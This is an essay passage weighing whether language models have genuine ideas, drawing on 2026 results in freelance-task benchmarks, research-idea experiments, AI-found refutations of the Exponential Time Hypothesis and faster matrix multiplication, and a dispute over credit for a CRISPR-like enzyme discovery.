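*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, from architectural drawings to interactive charts of survey data. People judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3 per cent, and gave scores of about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

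The best agent still fell short of the professional on well over half of the projects. But greater fluency alone would not have led to much improvement, because a client who orders a floor plan can't use a well-written description of one. The index does not separate analysis from drawing, animation and other skills, so it is only indirect evidence about analysis. Much of the gain could come from better use of software tools.

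### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues compared research ideas from a language model with those of experts in natural-language processing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how their system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the experts'.

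Only about 200 of every 4,000 rough ideas the model generated were distinct. An idea can also seem novel because nobody has tried it, sometimes because it doesn't work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from the model. Other experts then reviewed the results. The table shows how the average scores changed between the proposal and the finished project.

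| Measure | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas scored higher for effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83, before researchers tried them. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though this difference could be due to chance. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the experiment will turn out, and the model was evidently better at writing proposals that made them optimistic than at proposing methods that worked. Readers who trust fluent answers too much make a similar mistake.

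Yet the experiment does not support the claim that a text predictor can't have ideas. Once carried out, the model's proposals scored somewhat lower than those of researchers working in their own field, whose ideas also scored below 5. That would have been an extraordinary result for GPT-3. The study is also dated, because the proposals came from a 2024 model. That model never received the results of the projects, so it could not learn that an approach had failed and propose a better one.

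### A refuted hypothesis about hard problems

In mathematics, a system can often check whether an idea works without needing people to test it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Three weeks later came the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a kind of puzzle called 3-SAT.

A host choosing guests from a list of n people has many conditions to meet, each involving three of them, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". The problem is to determine whether any guest list meets every condition. Trying every possible list means checking 2^n of them, which is about a million for 20 people and a trillion for 40. The best method that people had found takes about 2^(0.39n) steps, so the work doubles with every two or three extra people instead of with every one.

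In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that such improvements had a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers might lower 0.39 to 0.2 or 0.1, but not below c. Many other results depended on the hypothesis. If it were true, for example, there would be no fast way to find a large group of people in a social network who are all friends with one another.

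Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction after n takes the place of c. With logarithms to base 2, it shrinks as follows:

| Number of people (n) | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 |
| 2^1,024 | 0.31 |
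| 2^65,536 | 0.06 |

The fraction eventually falls below any proposed value of c, so the hypothesis is false. Earlier methods had lowered the constant without eliminating it. The algorithm also counts the guest lists that meet the conditions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The method also doesn't speed up every hard problem. Translating a problem like finding a salesman's shortest route into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

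How the idea arose matters more to the dispute over text prediction. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, which the company posted a day after OpenAI announced its own. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Alongside the usual literature on 3-SAT, the paper cites books and articles about octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that rarely comes up in this field. These citations suggest that the model drew on distant parts of mathematics.

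Fourteen million tokens is about ten million words, far more than a person writes on one problem, but it allows very few guesses compared with what blind search would need. It is enough for 14,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible texts of that length has 4,699 digits. To succeed in so few attempts, the model must have been extremely good at choosing which ideas to try.

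Several independent checks support the result. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, and Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. Anthropic's version also has a Lean proof. A computer-checked proof can be hard for people to follow, but within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

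For 27 years, researchers had written papers that began by assuming the hypothesis was true. A program that only reproduced what people usually write about it would have assumed the same, much as GPT-3 repeated the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The Claude model found a correct argument that contradicted the consensus in its training text.

### Faster matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices for many tasks, including weather forecasting and running language models. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications for each of the n² numbers in the answer, or n³ in total. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that if each matrix is divided into four blocks, adding and subtracting blocks can reduce the number of block multiplications from eight to seven. Repeating this method within each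 block reduces the total to about n^2.81.

Over the next half-century, people lowered the exponent, mostly by small amounts. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists, among OpenAI's October results, a method whose exponent can be brought arbitrarily close to 2.25, with a proof in Lean.

| Method | Exponent | Work when the grid's width doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times as much |
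| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before 2026 | about 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

Other researchers have since proved the result in their own way. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month. Many experts had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. As with 3-SAT, a system trained on human writing reached a conclusion that most of the writers did not hold.

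### How many problems, and what kind

One or two results could be luck, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted many more. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, a period dominated by AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, which an Anthropic mathematician working with internal Claude models proved in November.

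Some famous conjectures have fallen to little more than a fast search. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 two researchers had a computer try combinations until it found that

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

That settled the question without any new idea about fifth powers. Most of the AI results are not counterexamples like this one. If they were, AI's record would be much weaker evidence of understanding. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also gives a share of about a fifth for OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372.

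The models also failed often. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or around 6 per cent of the total. Most of the rest of the 372 were solutions to special cases. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. A mathematician who solved 6 per cent of the major open problems that came up would be the best in history, but the method still failed on most of them.

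Anthropic describes an earlier result in which Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and that Sumner told it to try again. Claude then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis, but did not prove the hypothesis itself. Sumner chose the problem and pressed Claude to continue, but left the mathematical decisions to the model.

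### Whether success depends on a checker

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or merely "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". He argued that nobody could tell how well the method would work outside mathematics, because OpenAI had not explained how it built the system, what data it used or whether the model had revised its proofs after checking them.

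He is right that the proofs alone cannot show this. Developers can train a model on mathematics problems whose answers can be checked automatically, but there is no such check for whether a company should open a second factory. The research-idea experiment is consistent with his worry, because the model did worse where testing an idea took a person weeks of work.

There are two reasons to doubt that Lean explains most of the success. First, only 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof when released, so the model could evidently write much of this mathematics in ordinary prose. Second, a checker can reject a bad proof but cannot suggest an idea, such as using octonions, so the model has to propose ideas worth checking. Training on checkable problems may improve that ability more generally.

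The Remote Labor Index is better evidence against the narrow explanation. People judge the results, because no program can decide whether an architect's client would accept a drawing, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, to 41 per cent. That progress is hard to attribute to the use of Lean. But the score is still far short of the models' dominance in mathematics, and models may well continue to improve faster at work that programs can check. Repeating Si and colleagues' experiment with the models of late 2026 would test Marcus's suspicion directly.

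### Solved problems and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a different complaint in a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on their behalf in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". Liu (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, reports that they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians solving a problem is both a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for it.

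Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of insight because nobody could do it without any. Lectures, discussions and simpler proofs then made the solution easy enough for students to learn. If a company produces hundreds of solutions in one night, the number of people who understand anything new may hardly change. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT appeared on a website that labels how much of each submission people understand, and its label was "some parts".

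This is a serious argument about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't support the sceptics' claim that language models lack ideas. The medallists want to protect people's understanding. In their declaration they accept that AI could have correct and original ideas, but warn that those ideas will not come to life unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though no single person can fully absorb it, since many people wrote its proof over decades and it runs to thousands of pages. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The simpler refutations by O'Donnell and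 Kintali show that this can happen quickly, though theirs was one of the year's most prominent results and hundreds of others have had less attention.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use an unusual trick he had used for years, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". He also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A sceptic might still reply that the models only rearrange other people's ideas, but if reusing a known trick in an unexpected place doesn't count as having an idea, then much of human mathematics doesn't count either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also writes of "clever new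 ideas" in the papers and expects people to find further uses for them.

Fortnow places the models' limit higher, at the question of P versus NP, which is roughly whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. He believes it needs "new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. His view is at least falsifiable. But people have not found those techniques either, so a failure on P versus NP would not distinguish the models from the best human mathematicians.

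### Whose idea was the enzyme?

Crediting a model with an idea, even a valid proof, requires knowing where the idea came from, and a dispute in biology shows how difficult that can be to establish. Bacteria use a system called CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the evidence was an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses.

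Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

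If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found a pattern that was already known. Independent discovery is fairly common, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same hypothesis within days of each other. If Mestre is right, people supplied some of the judgement about where to look. A full record of the prompts and searches could help to decide between these accounts. The record is also incomplete in mathematics, where OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results.

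As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Noticing an unusual pattern contributes to biology, but explaining it takes laboratory work. The case is therefore much weaker evidence of new ideas than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct.

### What remains of the claim about predictive text

A system built on text prediction has refuted a hypothesis that was taken for granted in its training text, which is hard to explain if such systems can only become more fluent. The result also shows that they can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. Vallor predicted that GPT-3's successors would keep contradicting themselves as GPT-3 did. The result shows that this was wrong at least in mathematics, where one reversal partway through would ruin a proof.

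The narrower claim that text prediction alone would not have produced these results is still defensible, because the systems of 2026 also had later training and software that GPT-3 lacked.

The mathematics doesn't affect the argument about grounding either, since a proof about 3-SAT requires no experience of parties. It also doesn't show that a model will summarise a medical trial without exaggerating the result, so a doctor who wants to know which patients the trial covered still has good reason to read the paper.
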